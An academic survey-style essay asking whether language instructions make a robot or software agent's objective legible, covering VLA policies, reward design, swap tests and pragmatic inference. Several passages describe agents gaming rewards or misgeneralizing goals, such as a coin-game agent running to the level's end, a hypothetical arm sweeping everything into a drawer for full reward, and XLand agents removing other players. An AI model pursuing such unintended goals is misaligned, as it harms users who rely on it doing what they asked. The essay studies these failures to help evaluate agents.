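# Do Language Instructions Make an Agent's Objective More Legible, or Only Seem To?

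## Instructions, rewards and learned objectives

An instruction-following agent is a robot or program that receives its task in ordinary language and acts on it. A robot arm might be told to "put the bowl in the drawer", and a software agent built on a language model might be told to "fix the failing test". Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, call this setting language-conditional because the text is part of the task. They distinguish it from language-assisted learning, in which a text such as a game manual helps the agent learn faster but the agent could learn the task without it. Instructions also differ in how much they specify. "Go to the red hat" specifies an end state but not the route, while "go down the ladder and walk right immediately" specifies the movements.

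If a robot is told to put a bowl in a drawer and its arm reaches for the bowl, an observer who has read the instruction can explain the movement as an attempt to follow it. An agent that learned a video game from its score alone has no instruction to explain its behavior this way. The robot's instruction may correctly explain the movement, or it may describe only what its writer wanted while the arm moves for some other reason. Whether instructions make an agent's objective more legible, or only seem to, depends on how often each case occurs and whether an observer can tell them apart.

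Engineers describe such an agent as a policy, a function $\pi(a \mid o, \ell)$ that takes an observation $o$ and an instruction $\ell$ and returns a probability for each possible action $a$. For a robot arm, $o$ is usually a camera image and $a$ a small movement of the hand or gripper. The computer evaluates the function repeatedly, with $\ell$ fixed and $o$ changing as the arm moves. A function whose output doesn't change with the instruction is still a policy of this form.

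The best-known robot policies of this kind are now vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A developer starts with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, and trains it further on robot data to output movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that expressed robot actions as text tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters trained on 970,000 robot episodes, also represents actions as tokens. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* that OpenVLA turns one camera image and the instruction into a single sequence of tokens, then picks one of 256 bins for each number in the movement command. Each bin replaces a token that the language model seldom used.

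In the VLAs that Kadam and Parsa call hierarchical, a high-level model reads the user's instruction and issues an intermediate command, which may be a short text, a path drawn on the image or a picture of the goal. The low-level policy, which moves the arm, receives that command instead of the instruction. An observer who reads only the instruction therefore doesn't see the command the policy was given.

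### Three meanings of "objective"

"The agent's objective" can mean the instruction, the training reward or the learned objective, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

The instruction is the text $\ell$ of a person's request. This request is usually incomplete. For example, "put the bowl in the drawer" omits the requirement that the bowl stay intact.

The training reward is the score that an algorithm maximises when an agent learns by trial and error. Someone has to program it or derive it from data, and the result may not match the instruction. In the simulated pick-and-place tasks of Liu and colleagues, the robot earns 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object, and 1.0 for placing it successfully. If a programmer rewarded the bowl task by checking only whether the bowl ended up inside the drawer, a robot that swept everything on the counter into the drawer would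 earn the full reward.

The learned objective is the goal that best predicts what the trained policy does, including in situations unlike its training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended objective $R$, the reward that training maximises, from the behavioural objective $R'$, the reward that the agent appears to optimise in a changed environment. The two can differ. In one of the paper's games, only a coin brought reward, and during training it always stood at the far end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent still ran to the end.

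A claim about a learned objective can describe an agent's behaviour rather than something inside its network. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Their definition requires no internal representation of the goal and no "desire" to pursue it. It also allows several goals to be consistent with the same behaviour in the same setting.

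MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify this idea. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way. They suppose that the mouse wants the cheese and allow for any level of competence, from never reaching it to always reaching it. For each level they construct the most random behaviour that would achieve it, and they keep whichever best predicts the mouse's actual moves. The score is the average log-probability of those moves under this prediction, minus the log-probability under a coin toss. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2 and the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that goes there 80 per cent of the time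 scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. Because the score measures prediction rather than success, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69.

Such a score depends on the situations used to compute it. Two goals that lead to the same moves in every training situation get the same score there, and only a situation where they lead to different moves can distinguish them. The definition of a learned objective therefore has to cover situations outside training.

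*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification from goal misgeneralization. In goal misspecification, the designers specify the goal imperfectly, so the reward fails to capture what they wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the agent learns a goal that looked right during training but turns out wrong afterwards, which can happen even when the reward is perfect. Both can happen to the same agent, and the text of the instruction is the same in all of these cases.

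### How training uses the instruction

Most VLAs learn by imitation training. People steer a robot through a task, or a motion planner computes the movements, and the developers store each recording with an instruction attached. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(\tau,\,\ell) \in D} \; \sum_{t} d(\hat a_t, a_t), \qquad \hat a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell).$$

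Here $D$ is the collection of recordings $\tau$ with their instructions, $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at step $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the policy's action for the same image and instruction, and $d$ measures how far apart the two actions are. The instruction is used only as an input, and no term measures whether the bowl reached the drawer. A policy trained only this way has no training reward in the strict sense; the nearest equivalent is agreement with the demonstrator.

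In reward training the agent acts, receives a score, and changes its parameters so as to raise the expected total

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, \sum_{t=0}^{M-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \ell) \right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, $M$ is the length of the episode and $\gamma$ is a factor that usually gives later rewards less weight. In practice the algorithm makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected, and less probable if it led to less. The instruction now appears in two places. It is an input to the policy that produces the episode $\tau$, and it stands inside $R$, the check on whether the outcome satisfies the request.

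That check need not involve understanding the sentence. A simulator can look up the task and compare the positions of a few objects. Luketina and colleagues describe how researchers have also learned the reward from examples. Given pairs of instructions and goal states, one network learns to distinguish the goal states from the states that the policy visits, and the agent earns reward for reaching states that this network cannot distinguish from goals. The link between words and score is then also learned, and can have errors. For VLAs, imitation remains the default according to Kadam and Parsa, with reward training as a later stage. Reward training has recently become practical on real robots, for jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso.

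Under either formula, a policy can perform as well as possible while ignoring the instruction if the scene always determines the instruction. For example, if every training episode at a certain kitchen counter has the same instruction, the policy can identify the task from the image of the counter alone.

### The bowl and the drawer

Suppose that counter has a bowl on the left, a plate on the right and an open drawer below. A person types "put the bowl in the drawer", and the arm does so. At least three explanations could fit this behavior. The policy may follow the words, taking the object they name to the place they name. It may instead do what this scene always called for in training, where every episode at this counter involved the bowl, so any sentence would have had the same result. Or the word "bowl" may send the arm to the place where bowls stood in training, and a bowl happens to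 be there again.

Repeating the scene's usual task and going to the bowl's usual place are both shortcuts. In each, the agent relies on a cue that went with the right action in training, when it should rely on the meaning of the instruction. All three accounts predict the success that the person saw, and their predictions differ only when something changes.

| What the policy does | Someone moves the bowl | Someone types "put the plate in the drawer" |
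|---|---|---|
| Follows the words | The arm reaches for the bowl in its new place | The arm reaches for the plate |
| Repeats the scene's usual task | The arm may still find the bowl, if the scene looks familiar enough | The arm reaches for the bowl |
| Goes to the object's usual place | The arm reaches for an empty spot | The arm goes to where plates used to stand, and finds the plate |

Moving the bowl exposes an arm that goes to where objects used to be, but an arm that repeats its usual task may pass. That arm can be caught with a swap test, which changes the instruction and keeps the scene fixed. The swap test misses an arm that goes to old locations, because the plate is still in its usual place. An observer has to make both changes to rule out both shortcuts.

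Results from real models give reason to take the shortcuts seriously. Kadam and Parsa report results on LIBERO, the most widely used set of simulated tasks for VLAs. OpenVLA and another model, π0, both succeed more than 90 per cent of the time on the standard version, but drop to 0 per cent when the testers move the objects slightly. A later model, π0.5, still succeeds 38 per cent of the time on one group of tasks. In a separate set of altered tests, many models largely ignored the instruction. A success rate of zero does not settle which account is right, because it is equally consistent with an arm that reaches smoothly for the object's old position and an arm that flails. Only the smooth reach would count as goal misgeneralization for Shah and colleagues, who require the agent to stay competent while it pursues the wrong goal.

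### What makes an objective legible

An objective is legible if a reader can use the instruction to predict the agent's behaviour in new situations, with confidence that matches their accuracy. Roboticists use the word differently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines legible motion as movement that lets an observer "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". That observer infers the goal from the movement, whereas a reader of instructions starts with a stated goal and predicts the behaviour, which is closer to what Dragan and Srinivasa call predictability.

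Researchers can use tools from the study of explanations to measure how much the instruction improves predictions. In that field, simulatability means how well a person can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which the person predicts the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees one case and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Legibility requires counterfactual simulation, because a person could use any of the accounts of the bowl to predict what the agent does in the original training scene.

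*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) expresses the benefit of an explanation as a share of the improvement that was still possible. With the instruction in the explanation's place, the formula is

$$G = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the fractions of correct predictions that readers make with and without the instruction. A value of 1 means that the instruction makes every prediction correct, 0 means that it adds nothing, and a negative value means that it misleads. The comparison matters, because a reader who can see the counter may guess well from the scene alone. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) builds it into the procedure: people and language-model judges predict a model's behaviour in two phases, before and after they see its explanation.

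Readers can become more confident in their predictions without becoming more accurate, and accuracy alone does not show this. The definition therefore also compares $C$, the average probability that readers assign to their predictions being right, with $A$, the fraction that are right. Readers are overconfident when $C - A$ is well above zero. Overconfidence in some predictions can cancel underconfidence in others, so a stricter check is to group predictions by stated confidence and test whether, for example, 90 per cent of those made with 90 per cent confidence are right.

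An invented example shows how the two measures work together. Readers see photographs of new counters, each with four objects, and predict which object the arm will take. Without the instruction, they are right 40 per cent of the time and about 40 per cent confident. With it, they predict the object it names and are 95 per cent confident. If the policy follows the instruction and they are right 94 per cent of the time, $G$ is 0.9 and their confidence matches their accuracy closely. If the policy instead repeats each scene's usual task, accuracy may stay at 40 per cent. $G$ is then 0 and the readers are overconfident by 55 percentage points, so the instruction only seems to help them. Accuracy could also fall to 10 per cent if the experimenters chose instructions that mostly depart from the usual task. $G$ would then be −0.5, meaning the readers would have predicted better without the instruction.

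## The argument that instructions reveal what an agent is trying to do

The coin-game agent of Langosco and colleagues had learned from one fixed reward, so observers had to guess whether it was after the coin or the end of the level. As Luketina and colleagues point out, standard benchmarks for reward training typically test agents against only one or a few fixed rewards. An agent that takes instructions gives its observers more to work with. In its strongest form, the argument that this makes the agent's objective legible has five premises:

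1. An observer who sees only an agent's behaviour has to guess its goal, and several goals usually fit.
2. An instructed agent comes with a hypothesis about its goal, which someone wrote down before the agent acted: it will try to bring about what the instruction describes.
3. The hypothesis is in words that the observer already uses for objects and events, so the observer can use the same words to explain successes and failures.
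4. The instruction is an input. The observer can change it, work out what the hypothesis now predicts, and check whether the agent does that.
5. If the predictions keep coming true for new instructions in new scenes, the observer has good reason to treat the instruction as the agent's goal.

The conclusion is that an instructed agent's objective is more legible than that of an agent trained on one fixed reward.

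The second premise fits the view in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022) that explaining a system's behaviour essentially means building a model of that system. In this sense, an instruction is a very small model of the agent. In that paper, an AI system learns through training to supply a model of itself, but the writer of an instruction usually hasn't examined the agent, so the instruction may be a wrong model from the start.

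The vocabulary in the third premise is useful mainly when something goes wrong. An observer can say that the arm took the wrong object if it puts the plate in the drawer, or that it chose the wrong place if it leaves the bowl on the counter beside the drawer. A low score in a video game doesn't show what kind of error occurred.

The fourth premise, which makes swap tests possible, does the most to distinguish the two kinds of agent. Suppose an experimenter runs one on a counter with four objects, asking for each in turn. A policy that ignores the words will match the instruction in at most one trial in four on average, whichever object it prefers. Over ten such counters, or forty trials, it would average at most ten matches, so an arm that matched 38 times would almost certainly be using the instruction. In the coin game, experimenters can move the coin but cannot ask the agent for something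 else.

The first four premises are true of almost any agent that takes instructions. The fifth is conditional, and only evidence about a particular agent can show that the condition holds.

### Who has made the claim

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) state this claim directly in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two policies with rewards to rearrange coloured objects in a physics simulator. The high-level policy picks an instruction from a list of 80, or 240 in a more varied version of the simulator, and the low-level policy pushes objects for five steps to carry it out. Each instruction describes an arrangement, such as a matte cyan sphere to the right of a red ball, and the low-level policy earns its reward when the arrangement holds. Because the high-level policy acts by giving instructions in words, Jiang and colleagues call it "human-interpretable"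 and expect this to make failures easier to recognise and diagnose. They did not test this on readers. Their experiments measure how many instructions the agent completes and how quickly it learns.

Even if the claim is right, it covers only part of the agent. A reader of the instructions learns which arrangement the low-level policy was supposed to produce. But the high-level policy learned its own objective, such as ordering all the objects by colour, from a separate reward. The reader has to infer that objective from the sequence of instructions, much as an observer of the coin game has to infer a goal from movements.

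Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, built an agent that gives itself written instructions in a strategy game. They first had people play in pairs, with an instructor writing instructions such as "build 3 dragons" and an executor controlling the units. They then trained one model to imitate each role, using 5,392 games with about 76,000 instructions. The interpretability claim comes from a Facebook AI post by two of the researchers, *Teaching AI to plan using language in a new open-source strategy game* (2019), where they write that understanding an action "could be as simple as reading its internal transcript". This claim is also untested, and the closest evidence for it is the researchers' impression, from watching games, that the agent wrote and executed most instructions as a person plausibly would.

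The transcript is harder to read than the post suggests. The instructor model has to choose each order from sentences that human players wrote, so the order may only approximate its plan. The executor model also uses the five most recent instructions for each unit, and weights them differently from unit to unit. When Hu and colleagues restricted it to the current instruction, its win rate fell from 57.9 to 52.9 per cent. To explain why one archer moved, a reader therefore has to work out which of five orders the archer was acting on.

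In the same experiments, Hu and colleagues measured something close to legibility, although for another purpose. One model learned to predict the human executors' actions from the state of the game alone, and another also received the instructions. The negative log-likelihood, a penalty for assigning low probability to what the person did, was 3.15 without instructions and 2.88 with them, so the second model gave the recorded actions roughly 1.3 times as much probability. The instructions therefore contained information about what a human player would do next. But the predictor was a network, and the players were people whose job was to carry out orders rather than to win, so the result doesn't show how well a person can predict a trained executor.

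Luketina and colleagues are more cautious. They list interpretability among several possible benefits of language, which could shape an agent's internal representations into a form that people understand more easily, but they cite no test with readers. *Optimus-2* (2025), a more recent paper on a Minecraft agent, defines a sub-goal as "a natural language description of the observation-action sequence over a certain time". This definition is reasonable for recordings that someone has labelled accurately. Applied to the trained agent, it assumes that the behaviour will match the instruction, which is what the argument has to establish. *Optimus-2* does not use the definition to make any claim about human readers.

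### The objection that text is only a code

One objection is that the words have meaning only for the reader, because a policy receives a sentence as numbers. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game-playing agent with 256 benchmark goals, each described in words. A language model, which the developers leave unchanged, converts each description into a list of 512 numbers in advance, and the policy receives this list instead of the description. In an earlier agent, from *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), the network converts the sentence into weights that highlight parts of the scene. The paper concedes that one way the network uses these weights "might not be intuitive for humans", although it efficiently detects the object the sentence refers to.

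Suppose developers swap the words "red" and "blue" in every instruction and then train a policy from scratch. The policy should learn as well as before, because each word still goes with one colour. But a reader who sees "take the red bowl" will confidently predict the wrong bowl. A VLA would have more trouble with the swap because its vision-language model already associates "red" with red things, but enough training on robot data might override that association.

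DeepMind's XLand agents show that a goal can be readable without being text. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes training them on a huge variety of games in simulated 3D worlds. Each goal is a logical formula built from a set of 212 basic statements, such as one that is true when an opponent is near a purple sphere. The agent receives the formula as two six-by-six grids of numbers. One grid encodes the formula's structure, and the other contains a category number for each statement. The paper translates the goals into English only for human readers, for example as "Put purple sphere near black pyramid", and some early readers mistakenly thought the agents were following this text.

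When the list of goals is fixed, it makes little difference to an observer whether the agent receives phrases or category numbers, since anyone with the list can translate. The choice matters more for what the policy has to learn. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, its author argued that XLand's agents receive goals, but not "in language". The designers built the word "or" into the network, which processes each alternative in a goal separately, whereas a policy that reads sentences has to learn what "or" means. An observer may therefore have better grounds for trusting that an XLand agent handles "or" as intended than for trusting that a robot that takes typed commands does.

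The post also notes that the goals in DeepMind's demonstration video, which people wrote, are usually easier to understand than the training goals, which a program generated at random. One goal in the paper is to hold a purple sphere near a yellow sphere, or else to be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. The sentence is clear, but it is hard to picture what an agent with this goal will do. Researchers have also often claimed that goals in formal logic are readable without testing whether they are.

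The reply to the objection is that people share ordinary language, and its words can be combined in new ways. Someone who knows how an agent responds to "red ball" and "blue cube" can predict how it will respond to "red cube" without having seen it do so. They could not do this if each instruction were an arbitrary code number.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a policy can use this structure. They trained low-level policies on the same instructions in different forms. One policy read the sentences word by word. Another received a code from which a network could rebuild each sentence exactly, but the code was not made of combinable parts as the sentence was. The researchers split 600 instructions into training and test sets in two ways, once at random and once so that every test instruction, but no training instruction, had the word "red" in its first half. The table gives the average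 number of instructions completed in a 100-step episode.

| Form of the instruction | Random split, training | Random split, new | "Red" split, training | "Red" split, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Code without combinable parts | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random baseline | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

When given sentences, the policy did as well on randomly selected new instructions as on training instructions. It completed 60 per cent fewer instructions when "red" appeared in an unfamiliar position, though still far more than the baseline. A reader would probably be equally confident about an instruction with "red" near the beginning and one with "red" near the end, because neither looks stranger than the other. By the definition of legibility, this equal confidence is a problem even if the policy generalises fairly well.

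Jiang and colleagues also tried giving each instruction its own arbitrary label. This worked at least as well as sentences when there were few instructions, but became much worse as the number grew. Good performance on a short list of commands is therefore weak evidence that a policy combines the meanings of words, because the policy may have learned each command as a single label.

These results answer only half of the objection. A policy trained with "red" and "blue" swapped could combine words just as well and pass the same tests, if the tests swapped them too. When a policy can combine words, a reader can predict how it will respond to new instructions, but those predictions will be right only if the policy connects the words to the same things as the reader does.

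### What the argument needs in order to succeed

The argument holds only if the policy uses the instruction. Hu and colleagues report that their executor sometimes acted without any instruction. They attribute this partly to imitation of human players who did the same, and partly to a failure to learn how actions depend on instructions. Their executor also had the same information about the game as the instructor, so it could sometimes have guessed a sensible instruction without reading the one it was given. The instruction would then match the action without explaining it.

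The policy must also use the instruction in its ordinary meaning. One version of Hu and colleagues' executor added up the codes of the words, so it could not distinguish "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon". It still won 54.2 per cent of its games against an agent that used no instructions. The version that took word order into account won 57.9 per cent, and the agent without instructions won 41.2 per cent against a copy of itself. The version that ignored word order therefore got about three quarters of the benefit, which shows that a policy can win often while misreading instructions in a way that any person would notice. A policy can also lose the ordinary meaning of words after learning it, as happened with some words when researchers later used reward training in the same strategy game.

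Finally, the policy must have no further goal that matters. In XLand, the formula given to the agent also defines its reward. An agent might aim at the state the formula describes, or it might use the formula as information about how to earn reward, and its behavior would look the same either way as long as the formula and the reward agreed. Some further goals matter less than others. Stooke and colleagues observed that their agents would use a gadget to remove another player who was holding an object relevant to the agent's goal, whatever that player intended. Someone reading the goal might not predict this, but it does little harm in a game.

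A further goal matters when it leads to behaviour that the reader would care about and would not expect from the instruction. For example, a robot arm trained with rewards could learn to follow every instruction correctly but also to hurry, even if that meant chipping the bowl, because later rewards usually count for less. A swap test that checked only which object the arm took would miss this, because the arm would hurry whatever the instruction was.

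## Theory: what an instruction and successful behaviour leave undetermined

A robot arm that chips a bowl while hurrying to put it in a drawer has still done what its user asked. The instruction did not specify how much care to take, so it does not fully determine the objective, even for a policy that understands every word. Successful behaviour also does not show that the policy used the instruction, since an arm can put the bowl in the drawer a hundred times without using the sentence at all. Evidence that resolves one of these uncertainties can leave the other unresolved.

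### One sentence, many reward functions

Let $\xi$ stand for everything that happens in one episode at the counter. "Put the bowl in the drawer" fits every reward function in the following family, as long as the weights are not so large that leaving the bowl alone scores best:

$$R_w(\xi) = B(\xi) - w_1 D(\xi) - w_2 T(\xi) - w_3 M(\xi).$$

$B$ is 1 if the bowl ends up in the drawer and 0 otherwise, $D$ is the number of objects the arm damages, $T$ is the time in seconds, and $M$ is the number of other objects it moves. The sentence mentions only $B$.

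The weights can change which movement is best. Suppose a fast route takes 5 seconds and chips the bowl one time in ten, while a slow route takes 20 seconds and never chips it. Ignore $M$, and let the penalty for each second be 0.01. If the penalty for a chip is 1, the fast route scores 0.85 on average and the slow one 0.80. If the penalty is 2, the fast route's average falls to 0.75 and the slow one is better. A reader who has only the instruction doesn't know the penalty for a chip, so they cannot predict the route.

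Other matters are open in the same way, and each matters only in certain situations.

| Left open | Two objectives that fit the sentence | Where they lead to different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Get the bowl into the drawer; get it there without spilling anything | The bowl has soup in it |
| Speed | Finish as soon as possible; finish when it is safe | A child reaches across the counter |
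| Permitted means | Use any method; touch nothing but the bowl | A plate stands in the way |
| When to stop | Put the bowl in once; keep it in | Someone takes the bowl out again |

If a programmer scores only the final arrangement, the reward does not specify which means are permitted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies reward functions of this type, for which the desirability of an outcome is "independent of how it was generated". An arm that lifts the bowl over the plate earns the same reward as one that shoves the plate aside and then puts it back.

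*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a physical case of an unstated side effect. A robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat and a stove, and learned people's preferences by asking ten questions. The researchers left a different preference unspecified at the start of each condition. When the preference about the cat was missing, the standard method came to favour movements that took the knife substantially closer to the cat. Two other methods kept the knife away in every condition, so a robot can recover a missing preference if it asks about the right thing.

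*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact account of what such omissions do. It treats a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes the reward with only grass and dirt in mind, so it includes no penalty for lava. The robot later encounters lava and drives into it.

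Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the settings they had in mind. Let $w^*$ be the weights that Alice really wants, $\tilde w$ the weights she writes, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\tilde\phi$ list how much of each feature, such as grass or dirt, the robot encounters on average when it optimises $\tilde w$ in that environment. Bayes' rule then gives

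$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*),$$

where $\beta$ expresses how good a designer Alice is, $P(w^*)$ is what the robot believed beforehand, and $\tilde Z$ adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written. There is no lava in the training environment, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever she writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the numerator and $\tilde Z$. If the robot's earlier beliefs about the weights were independent of one another, Alice's reward teaches it nothing about lava.

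The argument also applies to sentences. Someone who types "put the bowl in the drawer" while looking at an empty bowl would type the same words whether or not they minded spilled soup, so the words are no evidence of whether they mind it. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) also makes this connection, because the listener in its model in effect treats a sentence as a proxy reward expressed in language.

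A robot that accounts for its uncertainty about the true reward can act cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated robot sample plausible rewards and choose the path that did best under the worst of them. On grid maps, it avoided lava that a robot taking the designer's reward literally would cross, although it did less well when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier. Such a robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, like a giant pot of gold. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that designers' errors follow one simple pattern, and it works only if something close to the true reward is among the candidates. A person reading an instruction has this last problem too, because they cannot allow for a side effect they haven't thought of.

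### How much people leave unsaid

People might avoid the problem by writing fuller instructions. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, measured how much people do write. They showed 35 people eight arrangements of red, green and blue objects in a box that all satisfied the same 12 rules. Each person then made eight new arrangements that followed the patterns they had noticed, described the patterns in their own words, and finally wrote them in a formal language that the researchers had just introduced. An algorithm inferred rules from the participants' arrangements. The table gives the share of people who expressed each rule, with three rules to a row.

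| Type of rule | Shown in arrangements | Written in ordinary language | Written in formal language |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour lies to a given side of another | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Every object touches another of its colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Objects fit into corners | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| Objects stay inside the box | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

On average, the arrangements expressed the 12 rules 92 per cent of the time and the written descriptions 61 per cent. Only one of the 35 people wrote that the objects belong inside the box. The others may have thought it too obvious to mention, especially since they were asked to describe patterns, not instruct a robot. But a robot that took the other 34 descriptions literally could place every object on the table outside the box.

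Some descriptions were vague as well as incomplete. Several people wrote that objects were "clustering" around a corner, but some of them always placed the objects against the walls and others only placed them nearby. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which rules a description expresses is subjective, so the percentages for language are approximate. The gap between 3 per cent and 74 per cent is too large for that subjectivity to explain.

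Although the formal language was more precise, it did worse. A precise language cannot supply a rule that its user leaves out. When a computer built an arrangement from each person's own formal rules, people tended to disagree that it matched what they had done.

Instructions also become less complete as tasks get longer. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked how they would instruct another person to do each one, collecting 750 instructions. The instructions averaged 9.1 words for tasks that needed one action and only 15.8 for tasks that needed three or more. The share of necessary actions, objects and destinations that people mentioned at all fell from 95% in the one-action tasks to 74% in the longest. The share they identified directly, without relying on the listener to infer it from the scene, fell from 89% to 27%. People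 described every action separately in the one-action tasks, but only about one in five actions in the longest. These measures cover what to move and where to put it, but not preferences about speed or breakage, so the instructions left out more than the figures show.

### What shared context can recover

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a position paper on multi-agent systems, is more optimistic. It argues that engineers inevitably lose information when they turn what people want into numbers, whereas "Language preserves intent." But people can also lose information earlier, when they put a wish into words, as those who forgot to mention the box did. The claim is more plausible if it means that a good listener can restore what the speaker left out.

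People constantly interpret a speaker's words by considering what else the speaker could have said, which linguists call pragmatic inference. In an example from Sumers and colleagues, Alice says that she ate some of the cookies. Bob concludes that she didn't eat all of them, because she would have said "all" if she had.

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applies this to preferences. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the most expensive may like JetBlue, may like expensive flights, or may like cheap flights but care more about the airline. The wording suggests that they like JetBlue, since they could have said "the expensive flight". The paper's model assumes that speakers choose words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe what they like in general.

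The model was tested on games in which one player received a random set of preferences over eight flight features and had to convey them to another. After reading a player's messages, the model had to pick that player's best option from new sets of three flights. It was right 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent for a version that used only which flight the words referred to, and 33 per cent for guessing. A predictor given three of the eight preferences exactly, and nothing about the others, scored 60.2 per cent. The wording therefore revealed something about the player's preferences beyond which flight was meant, but most of the objective remained uncertain.

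This result may be too high for ordinary instructions, because Lin and colleagues evaluated the model on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best. It may also be too low, because the preferences were random and the model couldn't rely on common knowledge, such as that most people like cheaper flights. The researchers also observed that even players who tried to describe everything left the trade-offs between features ambiguous. The example of the two routes to the drawer involves the same kind of ambiguity, since a user who writes "be quick but careful" hasn't said how many extra seconds the agent should take to avoid a chip.

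Sumers and colleagues separate instructions, which tell a listener what to do, from descriptions, which tell it what is valuable. In their experiment, 99 people advised tourists on picking mushrooms by either recommending a particular mushroom or stating the value of a feature, such as a colour. Most chose instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch, which the adviser could see, and descriptions when the tourist would also visit patches the adviser couldn't see. So people tend to give instructions when they have a particular scene in mind, but a legible objective has to support predictions about other scenes.

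A listener can partly make up for this by also inferring how far ahead the adviser was planning. A listener that did so earned an average of 0.94 in later patches, out of a theoretical maximum of 1.75, compared with 0.79 for one that took the advice literally. Most of the improvement came from instructions. Listeners that assumed a fixed planning distance earned 0.83 and 0.91. Sumers and colleagues warn that the inferences will be wrong if the listener's model of the speaker is wrong.

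Demonstrations can also provide context for an instruction. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot arm that hands someone a mug of coffee near a laptop. The instruction "Stay away" doesn't identify what to avoid, and a demonstration that curves around the laptop might reflect a preference for curved paths. Together they suggest avoiding the laptop. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and completes the instruction, giving all the possible completions if there are several. Combined with a technique for ignoring irrelevant details, this method beat earlier ones by up to 15 per cent with as little as about a fifth of the data.

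In the same experiment, what an instruction conveys depends heavily on how the listener interprets what it leaves out. Each of five features, including distance from the laptop and distance from the person's face, could be something to seek, something to avoid or irrelevant. That makes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ possible preferences, excluding the one in which nothing matters. Read literally, "stay away from the laptop" fixes one feature and leaves $3^4 = 81$ preferences. A listener who assumes that the speaker mentioned everything relevant is left with one. Hwang and colleagues' method makes this assumption, so when it interprets that sentence accurately, the robot is told to ignore everything except its hand and the laptop. The assumption is correct in their simulation, where unmentioned features were irrelevant. In a kitchen, people also leave things out because they are obvious, and someone who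 mentions only the laptop presumably doesn't want hot coffee near their face. Pragmatic reasoning therefore needs background knowledge to distinguish what is irrelevant from what is too obvious to mention.

Robot policies can do some of this reasoning. In Xu and Wu's simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 38.0 per cent of the time when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. Success fell only to 35.2 per cent when the policy had to work out from the scene which object or place was meant, but to 26.9 per cent when the instruction omitted this information, and to 22.8 per cent when the instruction gave only a purpose, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour.

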